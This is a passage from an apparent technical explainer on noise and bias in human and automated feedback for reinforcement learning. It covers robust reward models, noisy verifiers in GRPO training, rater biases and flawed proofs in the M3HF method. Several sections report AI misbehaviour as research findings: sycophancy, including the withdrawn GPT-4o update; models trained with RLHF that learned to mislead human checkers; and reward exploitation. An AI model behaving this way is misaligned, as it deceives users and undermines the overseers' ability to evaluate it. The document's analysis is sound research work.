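| Every direction in the space of features | n κ^(1−o(1)) + n/√m |
| One equilibrium and each agent's deviations from it | n √κ + n/√m + n/√T |

T is the number of optimisation steps, and κ^(1−o(1)) shrinks almost in proportion to κ. Ordinary noise contributes the term n/√m, which goes to zero as the data grow. The corruption term doesn't depend on m, so more data with the same share of corruption would not reduce it. If κ is 1%, then √κ is 10%, so the corruption term is much larger under the weaker coverage condition. For a single agent, Nika and colleagues report that an earlier method had an error of order κ^(1/4), or about 32% when κ is 1%, and that a later method reduced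 this to √κ.

Neither bound in the table comes with a practical algorithm. Nika and colleagues also give a faster algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time and has a √κ bound, but it finds only a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate their choices.

### Robust training of language models

The confidence sets above rely on simple reward models. For a neural network, developers can instead train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a guide to the uncertainty. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, used one network with five output heads, each of which gives a mean and a standard deviation for the reward of a response. The head with the smallest standard deviation supplies the usual, or *nominal*, reward. The objective is

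J_λ = λ · J_nominal + (1 − λ) · J_worst

where J_worst is the lowest return under any of the rewards in the set, and both terms include a KL penalty. Yan and colleagues avoid relying on the worst case alone because it often makes the policy too conservative.

They trained the language model Llama 3 8B Instruct with six values of λ from 0 to 1 and tested it on public benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading. After 200 steps, average accuracy was 0.99% higher with λ = 0.4 than with standard RLHF (λ = 1), and 1.40% higher with λ = 0.6. After 800 steps, the gains were 2.42% and 2.03%. On some benchmarks, standard RLHF made the model worse between steps 200 and 800.

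The gains are modest and may be somewhat inflated, because Yan and colleagues singled out these two values of λ on the same benchmarks used to measure the gains. The benchmarks also measure accuracy on fixed tasks, which may differ from what human raters would prefer.

In a separate test, training on the lowest of the five scores gave better results than training on the highest in 12 of 16 benchmarks. Another test simulated a useless reward model by replacing the scores with random numbers for 200 steps. Performance fell most when the model trained on a single random score, less when it trained on the lowest of several, and least when every response got the same reward. The lowest of several random scores varies less than a single one, so it adds less noise to the training.

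These results don't come with a certified value, because nothing ensures that the true reward lies within the range of the five heads. The lowest score is too high only when all five heads overrate a response. If each head does so half the time, this happens once in 32 times when their errors are independent, but half the time when their errors are identical. The five heads share most of their network, so they probably make many of the same errors. Yan and colleagues also cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that combining reward models reduces exploitation of the models' errors but doesn't eliminate it.

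### Why the starting policy can still be better

A certified value is a lower bound on the new policy's return, but the new policy can still do worse than the starting policy, whose return may have been well above that bound. Suppose the robot already uses the tray before it receives the three frozen ratings. The ratings' errors are all within the margin of 4.8, so R is in the uncertainty set and the certified value of 22 is correct. But under the robust policy the robot switches to stacking, and its return falls from 70 to 60.

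The inequality for pessimism limits such a loss to 2J_ρ(π₀), where π₀ is the starting policy. Here the limit is 96, which is more than the robot's entire return. The limit becomes small with plenty of ratings of the starting policy's actions, but it reaches zero only if those ratings leave no uncertainty. To rule out any loss, the developer would need an objective that compares the new policy with the starting policy under each reward in the set, because the robust objective depends only on the new policy's return.

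## Are the errors in human feedback zero-mean?

Only some errors in human feedback are zero-mean. A tired rater's slips may cancel over many ratings, but people also make errors that lean in one direction, such as overrating answers that sound confident. A rating scale or a yes-or-no label can also turn unbiased judgements into biased feedback. Bias that depends on the answer remains after averaging, so it can mislead an agent even when the noise is redrawn at every step.

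### Ratings on a limited scale

Suppose a rater's private judgement is too high or too low by 1 with equal probability, and the form accepts only scores from 1 to 5. An answer that deserves a 3 gets a 2 or a 4, which average to 3. But the form has no 6, so an answer that deserves a 5 gets a 4 or a 5, which average to 4.5. Similarly, an answer that deserves a 1 averages 1.5.

This does little harm if the errors have the same distribution for every answer. On a scale from 1 to 7 with normal errors and σ = 2, the robot's tray averages about 6.2 instead of 7, and stacking averages 5.6 instead of 6. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but the tray still ranks first.

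The ranking of answers can change when some are harder to judge than others. Suppose ratings stop at 5, and a technical answer deserves a 5, but raters' judgements of it are equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. It then gets a 5 or a 2 and averages 3.5. A simpler answer that deserves a 4, and that everyone judges correctly, averages 4 and wrongly ranks higher. Collecting more ratings doesn't correct this, because the averages settle closer to 3.5 and 4.

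### Right-or-wrong labels

Many developers now train language models on labels that mark each answer as right or wrong. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks the answer, for example by running code or comparing a number with a reference solution. These programs make mistakes, as people do, and the same mathematics applies to both kinds of error.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe the mistakes with two constant rates. The checker accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ₁. If R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average label is

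E[F | R] = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) R

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, correct answers get an average label of 0.8 and wrong answers get 0.1. The errors are not zero-mean for either kind of answer, yet a policy that is correct more often still gets a higher average label. This holds whenever the two rates sum to less than 1. If they sum to 1, the labels contain no information about correctness, and if they sum to more than 1, the ranking of policies reverses.

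The smaller reward gap between correct and wrong answers still matters when training includes a KL penalty. Because the gap is 0.7 instead of 1, the same penalty is about 1.4 times as large relative to it.

El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, work out the effect for *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common algorithm for this kind of training. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt. It gives each answer an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every update finds the exact optimum and the reference policy stays fixed, the new odds of a correct answer are

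reference odds × exp( (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) / (βs) )

where s is the standard deviation of the noisy labels under the current policy. The multiplier is greater than 1 whenever the rates sum to less than 1, so the policy always does better than the reference.

However, noise lowers the accuracy at which the policy settles. Suppose the reference policy is correct 30% of the time and β = 1. By our calculation, clean labels take the policy close to 100%, but labels with the error rates above leave it at about 64%. With clean labels, s shrinks towards zero as the model gets the prompt right more often, which magnifies the remaining differences until they outweigh the penalty. Noisy labels prevent this magnification by keeping s from shrinking.

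### When the error rate depends on the answer

All this assumes that the two rates are the same for every answer to a prompt. Suppose instead that a model can answer in a plain style, which is correct 70% of the time, or in a confident style, which is correct 60% of the time. Raters reject 10% of correct answers in both styles. They accept 10% of wrong plain answers, but 50% of wrong confident ones. The average labels are

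- plain: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66
- confident: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

A model that starts with an equal mix of the two styles is correct 65% of the time. Training on these labels moves it towards the confident style, and its accuracy falls towards 60%. The error rates within each style sum to less than 1, but this does not guarantee that training improves accuracy when the rates differ between styles. In this example (the numbers are ours), the ranking of the two styles reverses once raters accept more than 30% of wrong confident answers.

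Automated checkers also tend to err in one direction. Cai and colleagues cite research in which language models acting as judges accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a promise to solve the problem step by step. Programs with fixed rules tend instead to reject correct answers. In one set of mathematics problems, more than 38% of the answers that such a program marked wrong were correct, and many had been rejected because the model wrote the right number in an unexpected form.

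### What noise adds to comparisons

Noise can be useful in comparisons because it makes the chance of picking the better option depend on the size of the true gap, D. If raters pick the option with the higher noisy score, as in the first section, and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, that chance is Φ(D/(σ√2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is Thurstone's model. Errors with a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, give the Bradley–Terry model instead.

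Raters who never erred would always prefer the tray to stacking and stacking to single trips. The robot could learn the ranking from their choices, but not the size of the gaps. With σ = 2, the tray beats stacking 64% of the time and single trips 86%. From these shares, the robot can work backwards to gaps of 1 and 3.

When an outcome is uncertain, the robot needs to know the gaps in value between the possible outcomes, because their ranking alone can't settle the choice. Suppose the tray is sometimes missing, and a robot that went to fetch it then has to make single trips. If the tray is there 60% of the time, going for it is worth 5.8 points on average, less than the 6 for stacking. If it is there 70% of the time, going for it is worth 6.1, more than stacking.

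But the shares determine only the ratio D/σ, so this method works only if the noise is the same in every comparison. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in accuracy, which is hard to judge (σ = 2), or only in layout, which is easy to judge (σ = 0.5). A true gap of 1 gives a 64% share for accuracy and 92% for layout. A reward model that assumes σ = 2 for both will estimate the gaps as 1 for accuracy and 4 for layout. It will then score half a point of better layout above a full point of better accuracy, even though the raters' private errors average to zero.

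### Disagreement between people

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported that their training-data labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every comparison had one right answer and each labeller erred independently, this figure would mean each was wrong about 16% of the time.

Agreement is a poor measure of error. Two people may disagree because they want different things, without either making a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that most of the disagreement they studied came from sources such as unclear requests and differing tastes in style. Conversely, raters who share a bias can agree and all be wrong.

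Treating disagreement as noise changes what the agent optimises. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A by 1 point, and 40% prefer answer B by 4 points. On average, B is better by 1 point. If everyone picks their own favourite without error, A wins 60% of comparisons, so a reward model ranks it first. More data would not change that ranking. Random error in each person's choices would help here. If people chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, those with the weaker preference would choose against it more often, and A would win only 45% of comparisons.

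*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses the general problem of *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. It proves that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks options by their *Borda count*, which is how often an option wins on average against the alternatives. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average value, and adding other options to the comparison can change it. The paper's method estimates a distribution of scores for each response, so developers can treat a wide spread as a sign that the average may hide a conflict.

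### Errors that many people share

Several studies have found biases that raters share. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed existing human comparisons and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. People and reward models sometimes chose a well-written response that agreed with a user's mistaken belief over one that corrected it.

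Length has a similar effect. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) trained language models with a reward that depended only on length and reproduced most of the improvement they had obtained from ordinary reward models. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, 2023) found that raters noticed fewer factual errors when text sounded assertive, as in the confident-style example above.

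If a rater really prefers long answers, that preference is part of the intended guidance G, so it is not an error in the noise model. But a rater who misses a false statement because of its tone has made an error, since they would have judged the answer differently had they noticed it. The learner receives the same kind of misleading signal in both cases.

Training can also make human evaluators err more often. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check models' answers under time pressure, before and after RLHF. The models got no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. A developer who measures the error rate on the starting policy may therefore underestimate it for the trained policy.

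### Feedback that depends on the current policy

People also judge an action against what they have come to expect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), online participants trained a virtual dog and gave the same behaviour more positive feedback when the dog had previously done worse. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback often resembles an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour.

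For the untrained robot, whose average reward is 5.67, such a trainer would give the tray +1.33, stacking +0.33 and single trips −1.67. Once the robot always uses the tray, the ratings would be 0, −1 and −3. The ranking is correct both times. If the robot uses each rating immediately for a policy-gradient step, the shift does no harm, because subtracting the policy's average reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm, COACH, on this fact.

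Pooling old and new ratings in one reward model can mislead the robot, even if no rating contains random error. Suppose most ratings of stacking are early and average +0.33, while most ratings of the tray are later and average 0. The reward model will rank stacking above the tray, although the trainer never preferred it.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become noticeably *sycophantic*, flattering users, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.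 It also acknowledged that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

The case shows how a shared bias can get through testing. It is not a clean experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small comparison seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. A test that collects the same kind of rating from the same kind of user will tend to repeat the bias in the training data.

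### Which wrong labels do the most damage

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compares random errors with errors that depend on what the rater sees. For each pair of short clips of simulated robots, a script marked the clip with the higher true return as preferred. The researchers then reversed 10% to 40% of these labels in various ways and trained each robot five times per setting.

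They trained the robots with RIME, a method that Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2024 to filter out wrong labels. RIME keeps labels that agree with the reward model's prediction and reverses those that strongly contradict it. It works well when up to about 30% of labels are reversed at random. The table gives the average returns for HalfCheetah, a two-legged simulated runner.

| Which labels are wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
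|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Mostly pairs of similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Pairs that the reward model scores almost equally | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| A mix of the last two criteria | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

At a 40% error rate, the robot still learned something when the wrong labels were chosen at random, but nothing when the errors fell where the reward model was least certain. RIME has little chance of catching such errors because it relies on the reward model's predictions, which are uncertain for those pairs. Across all the noise types, RIME was not consistently the best of four methods in 94% of the HalfCheetah settings, even though the other three are not designed to detect wrong labels.

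Results varied a lot between runs and between robots. On Walker, another simulated robot, errors on similar clips were much less harmful than random ones at a 40% error rate, with an average return of 360 compared with 120. Li and colleagues suggest that similar clips tend to have similar true rewards, so confusing them does little harm.

Li and colleagues also replaced the script with language models that can interpret images. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the smallest model chose wrongly 46% of the time, mostly between near-identical images. The agent still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. For a larger model with a 7% error rate, random errors instead gave the better return (−22, compared with −158 for the model's own errors), but Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once.

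### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the two error rates of right-or-wrong labels, the obvious remedy is to undo their effect on the average. Cai and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues both replace the label F with

(F − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, an accepted answer counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14, so correct answers average 1 and wrong ones 0. Both papers point out that this correction has no effect in standard GRPO, which removes any shift or change of scale by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

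El Mansouri and colleagues therefore ran most of their tests with a variant that skips the division. By our derivation, the correction in that variant multiplies every advantage by the same number. Apart from step size, this is equivalent to reducing the KL penalty by 30% for the rates above.

Cai and colleagues prefer a second correction, which needs only ρ₁. It weights accepted answers by ρ₁ and rejected ones by ρ₁ − 1, which in both cases is the label minus the constant 1 − ρ₁. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected policy gradient, so the uncorrected gradient must already point in the right direction on average. So when the error rates are constant, these corrections can change the size and variance of the updates, but not their average direction.

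They can still improve results. El Mansouri and colleagues trained two small language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with artificial errors in the labels:

| Model | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction | Accuracy with clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10% | 20% | 69.4% | 71.2% | 74.3% |
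| Qwen3-0.6B | 40% | 50% | 48.4% | 56.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10% | 20% | 59.8% | 71.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40% | 50% | 35.0% | 38.5% | 65.7% |

In the third row, the corrected labels gave better results than clean ones, so the improvement can't come only from removing bias. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may also help the model generalise. They then measured the error rates of existing reward models used as checkers. One accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones, and correcting for these errors raised the Llama model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. A reward model for code accepted 53% of wrong programs, and correcting for its errors raised accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points.

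Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depend on the answer's format. Their checker accepted 20% of wrong answers, and rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Without correction, training lowered a small Qwen model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. With the two corrections, accuracy rose to 31.2% and 31.9%. The corrected runs also bypassed GRPO's usual reward scaling, which may explain some of the difference. The errors in this test also concerned only the format. A correction based on average rates would not restore the right ranking in the plain-and-confident example, because both styles would receive the same adjustment.

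### How much label noise can training tolerate?

Three studies from 2026 appear to disagree. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the language model Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems. Each time the model attempted a problem, they reversed every test result for its group of answers with probability p. Average performance stayed within 1 percentage point of training without reversals for p up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. It fell substantially once p reached 40%.

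Reversing all the results in a group changes the sign of every advantage, so if this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the clean one. At p = 20%, the average advantage is 40% smaller but keeps the correct sign. According to Plesner and colleagues' summary, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) likewise predicts that noise of this kind mainly affects the speed of learning as long as the labels remain informative. It also warns that labels made by AI models can have systematic biases.

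Plesner and colleagues found signs that the structure of the noise matters. With 10% noise, the best score was 0.864 when they reversed results separately for each answer and 0.891 when they reversed whole groups, compared with 0.900 with clean labels. They also replaced the tests with two language-model judges, with one run each. With the larger judge, the score peaked at 0.871. With the smaller one, which accepted more wrong programs, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave rose, much like the overoptimisation described earlier.

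Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, conclude that noise does more harm than earlier work suggested. Shao and colleagues had reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers to mathematics problems came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those "wrong" answers and found that 8 were right. They used a stronger language model and manual checks to remove about 16% of the dataset, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. Its accuracy was 8–10% lower than with clean data, and about the same as when they rewarded only the format of the answer.

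Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that tolerance of noisy labels depends on the model and the subject. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with noisy labels. Once half of the labels were wrong, Llama models did worse on mathematics and Qwen models did worse on graph problems. Llama's training reward was almost the same however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it memorised them. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier training. After they trained a Llama model on more mathematical text and worked examples of reasoning, it improved even with noisy labels.

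Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "noise rate". When Plesner and colleagues set p to 50%, every verdict was random, and only an unchanged penalty for badly formatted answers still carried information. Zhu and Kang found a loss of only a little over 3% on one benchmark when half of the problems had a wrong reference answer. The other half were still correct, and the model can learn methods from them that also work on other problems. At low rates, the two studies hardly conflict. Zhu and Kang report a loss of 1.5% with 10% wrong labels, and the confidence intervals in the programming study are wide enough to include such a loss.

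It also matters whether the errors are redrawn each time an answer is graded. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time, so a correct program that failed once would probably pass the next time, and they make no claim about persistent bias. If the reference answer is wrong, the noise is fixed. The grader rejects the correct answer and accepts the same wrong one on every pass through the data, which reverses the ranking of those two answers.

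This is especially harmful if the model already tends to give that wrong answer. In the data Zhu and Kang used, the wrong answers came from the model itself. The model earned 149% more reward on them than on clean labels, because training rewarded mistakes it was already likely to make.

The experiment closest to ordinary human error used BIRD, a dataset in which people had translated questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples by hand and corrected 372 of them. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected version. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original labels. Adding the second correction from Cai and colleagues did not consistently improve accuracy, which remained 5.1% to 16.3% lower than with the corrected labels. The human errors depended on the question, often because its wording was ambiguous,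 so a single error rate could not describe them.

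## Does the published guarantee for repeated rounds go through?

The published guarantee does not hold. It was made for M3HF, a method in which people comment on a team of agents over several rounds of training. Wang and colleagues claimed in March 2025 that zero-mean, bounded-variance noise in the comments would not make the team worse than it was at the start. In June 2025 they replaced this with a different claim that doesn't mention noise. Both claims have small counterexamples. M3HF does have one valuable safeguard, since it measures performance under the original reward after every round.

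### How M3HF uses feedback

M3HF is for tasks where R is known but hard to learn from, for example because the agents earn almost nothing until they finish a long job. The main test was a version of the video game *Overcooked* in which three chefs chop vegetables, put them on a plate and deliver the salad.

The agents first train on R. They then pause and record some episodes, and a person watches the video and comments in ordinary language. A large language model works out which agent each comment is for and turns it into a reward function by filling in a template. The main templates are

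- distance: minus the distance between two things, such as a chef and the onion
- action: 1 point whenever the agent takes a particular action
- status: 1 point whenever an object is in a particular state, such as "chopped"

If someone suggests that the red chef fetch the onion, that chef loses points at every step in proportion to its distance from the onion.

Each agent has a pool of reward functions, which at first contains only R, and trains on a weighted sum of them. When a new reward joins the pool and brings the total to M, the weights change as follows:

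1. The new reward gets a weight of 1/M.
2. The weight of the m-th reward shrinks by a factor of α^(M−m), where α is between 0 and 1, so older rewards shrink more.
3. The algorithm divides all the weights by their sum.
4. If performance under R has improved since the previous round, the newest weight rises by a small amount β. Otherwise it falls by β, but not below zero.

Step 4 compares the policy trained with the new reward to the previous policy. The algorithm can therefore lower a harmful reward's weight only after the agents have trained on that reward. It also adjusts only the newest weight, so it adjusts each weight only once. If β is small, a harmful reward keeps most of its weight.

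The decay in step 2 is a bigger problem. In the published algorithm, R is the oldest reward in the pool, so its weight shrinks fastest. With α = 0.9, and leaving out step 4, R's share of the total weight falls to 64% after one round of feedback, then to 44%, 31%, 21% and 14%. A harmful reward from the first round decays more slowly, so its weight relative to R grows by a factor of 1/α in every later round.

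### The March 2025 guarantee

The first version assumes zero-mean, bounded-variance noise in each feedback reward, as in the first section. Its Proposition 4.2 is

E[J_R(π_k)] ≥ E[J_R(π₀)] − ξ_k

where ξ_k is an allowance for some loss. (Wang and colleagues write it as ε_k, but ε already stands for the noise here.) This resembles the "no expected loss" claim from the first section, apart from the allowance. The proof makes three assumptions:

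- All rewards lie between −R_max and R_max.
- Training on a fixed reward eventually produces a policy whose return under that reward is within ξ of the best possible.
- The measured change in performance under R is accurate.

The proof uses E[ε] = 0 to remove the noise from the expected return, allows a loss of ξ for each round of imperfect training, and sums these allowances over K rounds.

Removing the noise in this way ignores the selection effect, because the agents choose their policy after the noise is in the reward.

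The household robot provides a counterexample. Suppose it already uses the tray, and someone rates each method once with independent normal errors and σ = 2. The ratings are otherwise correct, so G = R. With α = 0.9, R has 64% of the weight and the ratings have 36%, so the robot trains on R + 0.36ε. Even if it finds the exact best policy for this reward, it has about a 16% chance of switching to stacking. Its expected return therefore falls from 70 to about 68.4, although the proof implies that perfect training causes no loss.

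Mixing in R helps, because a robot trained on the ratings alone would lose 5.6 points on average. But further rounds don't reduce the noise, even when every round brings new, independent ratings. Although the errors partly cancel, each round also shifts weight from R to the ratings. We calculate, again without step 4, that the noise in the mixture has a standard deviation of 0.71 after one round and 0.79 after five.

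The total allowance of ξK is also a problem because it grows with the number of rounds. If training can fall short by 2 points of return per round, the guarantee after twenty rounds allows a loss of 40 of the robot's 70 points. This growth is avoidable when the agents train on R itself, because every round then ends within ξ of the best possible return. The policy is therefore at most ξ worse than π₀ after any number of rounds.

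With several agents, the assumption about training is also stronger than it looks. In M3HF's update rule, each agent finds its best policy assuming its teammates keep their current ones. Suppose two robots are both fetching plates when one of them should be fetching glasses. Each robot's best response is to switch to glasses, so both switch, and in the next round both switch back. The team never improves, even though each robot responds perfectly to the other's previous policy. Real training changes policies gradually, which makes such a cycle less likely but doesn't rule it out.

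Even a correct proof would give only a weak guarantee, because the comparison is with π₀, which in M3HF has had little training on a reward that is hard to learn from. A team that stopped improving after the first human comment would satisfy the guarantee, even if further training on R alone would have made it much better.

### When correct guidance changes the best policy

So far we have assumed that the intended guidance G equals R. If it doesn't, feedback can lower performance without any noise at all.

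Take the person from the first section who hates the rattle of the tray. They rate the tray 5, stacking 6 and single trips 4 in every round. Let α be 0.9 and β be 0.05, and suppose the robot starts with the tray.

After the first round, R has 64% of the weight. The tray is worth 6.29 points in the mixture and stacking is worth 6, so the robot keeps using the tray. Performance under R hasn't improved, so the weight of the ratings falls by 0.05. After the second round, R's weight is down to 46%. The tray is now worth 5.92 points, so the robot switches to stacking and its return falls from 70 to 60.

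Step 4 then lowers the newest weight by 0.05, but this raises R's share only to 48%, and the robot prefers the tray only if that share is above 50%. The robot therefore keeps stacking even if the person never comments again.

Some extra rewards can never change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this for *potential-based shaping*. The designer chooses a function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and adds

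γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. A policy then earns the following extra return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancels, except −Φ(s₀) and a last term that vanishes if Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. The extra return therefore depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy and does not change their ranking.

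Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, that near-optimal policies therefore also remain near-optimal. This matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

Klassen also describes a well-known failure of ordinary shaping. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported rewarding a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. With a potential that rises towards the goal, riding away would have cancelled the reward for riding towards it.

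Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling by a positive constant can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. The notes *Reward Shaping* add that this converse depends on a technical condition on the transitions between states. Other extra rewards don't always do harm, as the first round of rattle ratings shows.

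M3HF's templates are not potential-based. The distance template penalizes the chef for every step it spends away from the onion, including the steps it needs to fetch a plate. To make it potential-based, we could set Φ to minus the distance, so that the chef gains points for approaching the onion and loses them again for moving away.

The status template can even reward the team for not finishing. Suppose the two newest comments reward a chef for having the lettuce and the tomato chopped. It then earns points at every step while the chopped vegetables wait on the counter. Delivering the salad earns 200 points under R and ends the episode. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, putting off the delivery by one step costs about 1% of its value. After five rounds with α = 0.9, R has 14% of the weight, so a step's delay costs about 0.3 points in the mixture. The two newest rewards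 together pay 0.39 points per step, so the chef does better by waiting until the time limit is near. (This is our calculation, and it leaves out the other comments and step 4.)

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends the guarantee for potential-based shaping to multiple agents. It proves that this shaping does not change a game's Nash equilibria, which are sets of policies from which no agent would gain by switching alone. This is useful for M3HF because its chefs have different reward pools and so no longer share a single goal. But a game may have several equilibria, and shaping could still affect which one the agents learn.

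### The June 2025 guarantee

The revised Proposition 4.2 covers any sequence of feedback, however bad. Write Δ_k for the change in performance under R in round k. The claim is that after K rounds

J_R(π_K) − J_R(π₀) ≥ (sum of all the positive Δ_k) − δ

where δ is a constant that doesn't depend on K. (The proposition itself subtracts δ − ξ, but the proof ends with δ.) The team would thus keep all its gains from good feedback and lose at most a fixed amount from bad feedback.

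Suppose performance alternately falls by 1 and rises by 1. After 20 rounds, the gains add up to 10 but performance is back where it started, so δ must be at least 10. After 200 rounds, δ must be at least 100, and it keeps growing this way, so no constant is large enough for every number of rounds.

The weight rule can produce this pattern when it works as intended. For example, a bad comment lowers performance by a point, the rule removes the bad reward, and performance recovers. In the proposition, the recovery counts as a gain, but the earlier loss isn't subtracted.

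The mistake is in the first step of the proof, which equates the change in performance from one successful round to the next with the gain in the later round. That is true only if no performance was lost between the two rounds, which is what the proposition was supposed to establish.

The claim is also too strong in what it implies about convergence. Rewards are bounded, so returns are too. If the proposition were true, total gains and total losses would therefore each have a fixed upper limit, and performance would have to settle at a single value even if the people giving feedback changed their minds in every round.

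The proof's second step concerns a run of bad rounds after a successful one. According to this step, the rule reduces the weight of each bad reward and eventually sets it to zero, so the earlier policy "remains largely unchanged". But as we saw, the rule adjusts each weight only once.

To calculate δ, the proof uses Lemma B.1, which compares the best policies before and after a new reward joins the mixture. Let R_old and R_new be the two mixtures, and π and π′ the best policies for them. The lemma states that

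J_R(π) − J_R(π′) ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) · max|R_old − R_new|

where the maximum is over all states and actions. So if a new reward changes the mixture only slightly, performance under R should fall only slightly.

This is false even with one state and two actions. Suppose R gives 1 point for the first action and 0 for the second, while an older feedback reward and a new one both give 0 for the first and 1 for the second:

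| | Weight of R | Weight of old feedback | Weight of new feedback | Value of first action | Value of second action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| After | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The best policy switches from the first action to the second, so the return under R falls from 1/(1 − γ) to 0. The mixture has changed by only 0.02, so by the lemma the return should fall by at most 0.04/(1 − γ), but the actual fall is 25 times that.

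The inequality holds when both policies are evaluated under the old mixture. The loss under that reward is 0.02/(1 − γ), well within the limit. The lemma is wrong because it replaces the mixture with only one of its parts, R.

Bounded rewards guarantee that a run of bad rounds can't lower the return by more than 2R_max/(1 − γ), because no two policies' returns can differ by more than that. But with a largest reward of 200 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 40,000 points, while a successful *Overcooked* episode earns a little over 200. The first step of the proof also fails, so the proposition would remain unproven even with a δ this large.

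### How to repair the claim

The simplest repair is to restore the previous policy whenever performance under R falls. Each round then either adds its gain or changes nothing. If the measurements are accurate, J_R(π_K) equals J_R(π₀) plus the sum of the gains the team kept, and no δ is needed. This holds even if the feedback is noisy, biased or malicious.

The algorithm must also restore the old reward mixture. Otherwise the next round of training would start from the good policy but could lead back to the bad one. In the rattle example, the robot would try stacking, find that its return had dropped to 60, go back to the tray and discard the second set of ratings.

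Restoring policies has two drawbacks. The agents still have to try each new policy, so a robot may break some dishes before it goes back to the old one, unless the trial is in a simulator. The rule also rejects changes that help only later. Three chefs who start dividing the work may get in each other's way at first, and the algorithm would undo the change before they had learned to coordinate.

The guarantee also depends on measuring performance accurately. M3HF estimates performance by averaging over recorded episodes, and Wang and colleagues prove that this average converges to the true value as the number and length of the episodes grow without limit. With a limited number of episodes, a worse policy can look better by chance, so the decision to keep a policy needs a statistical test.

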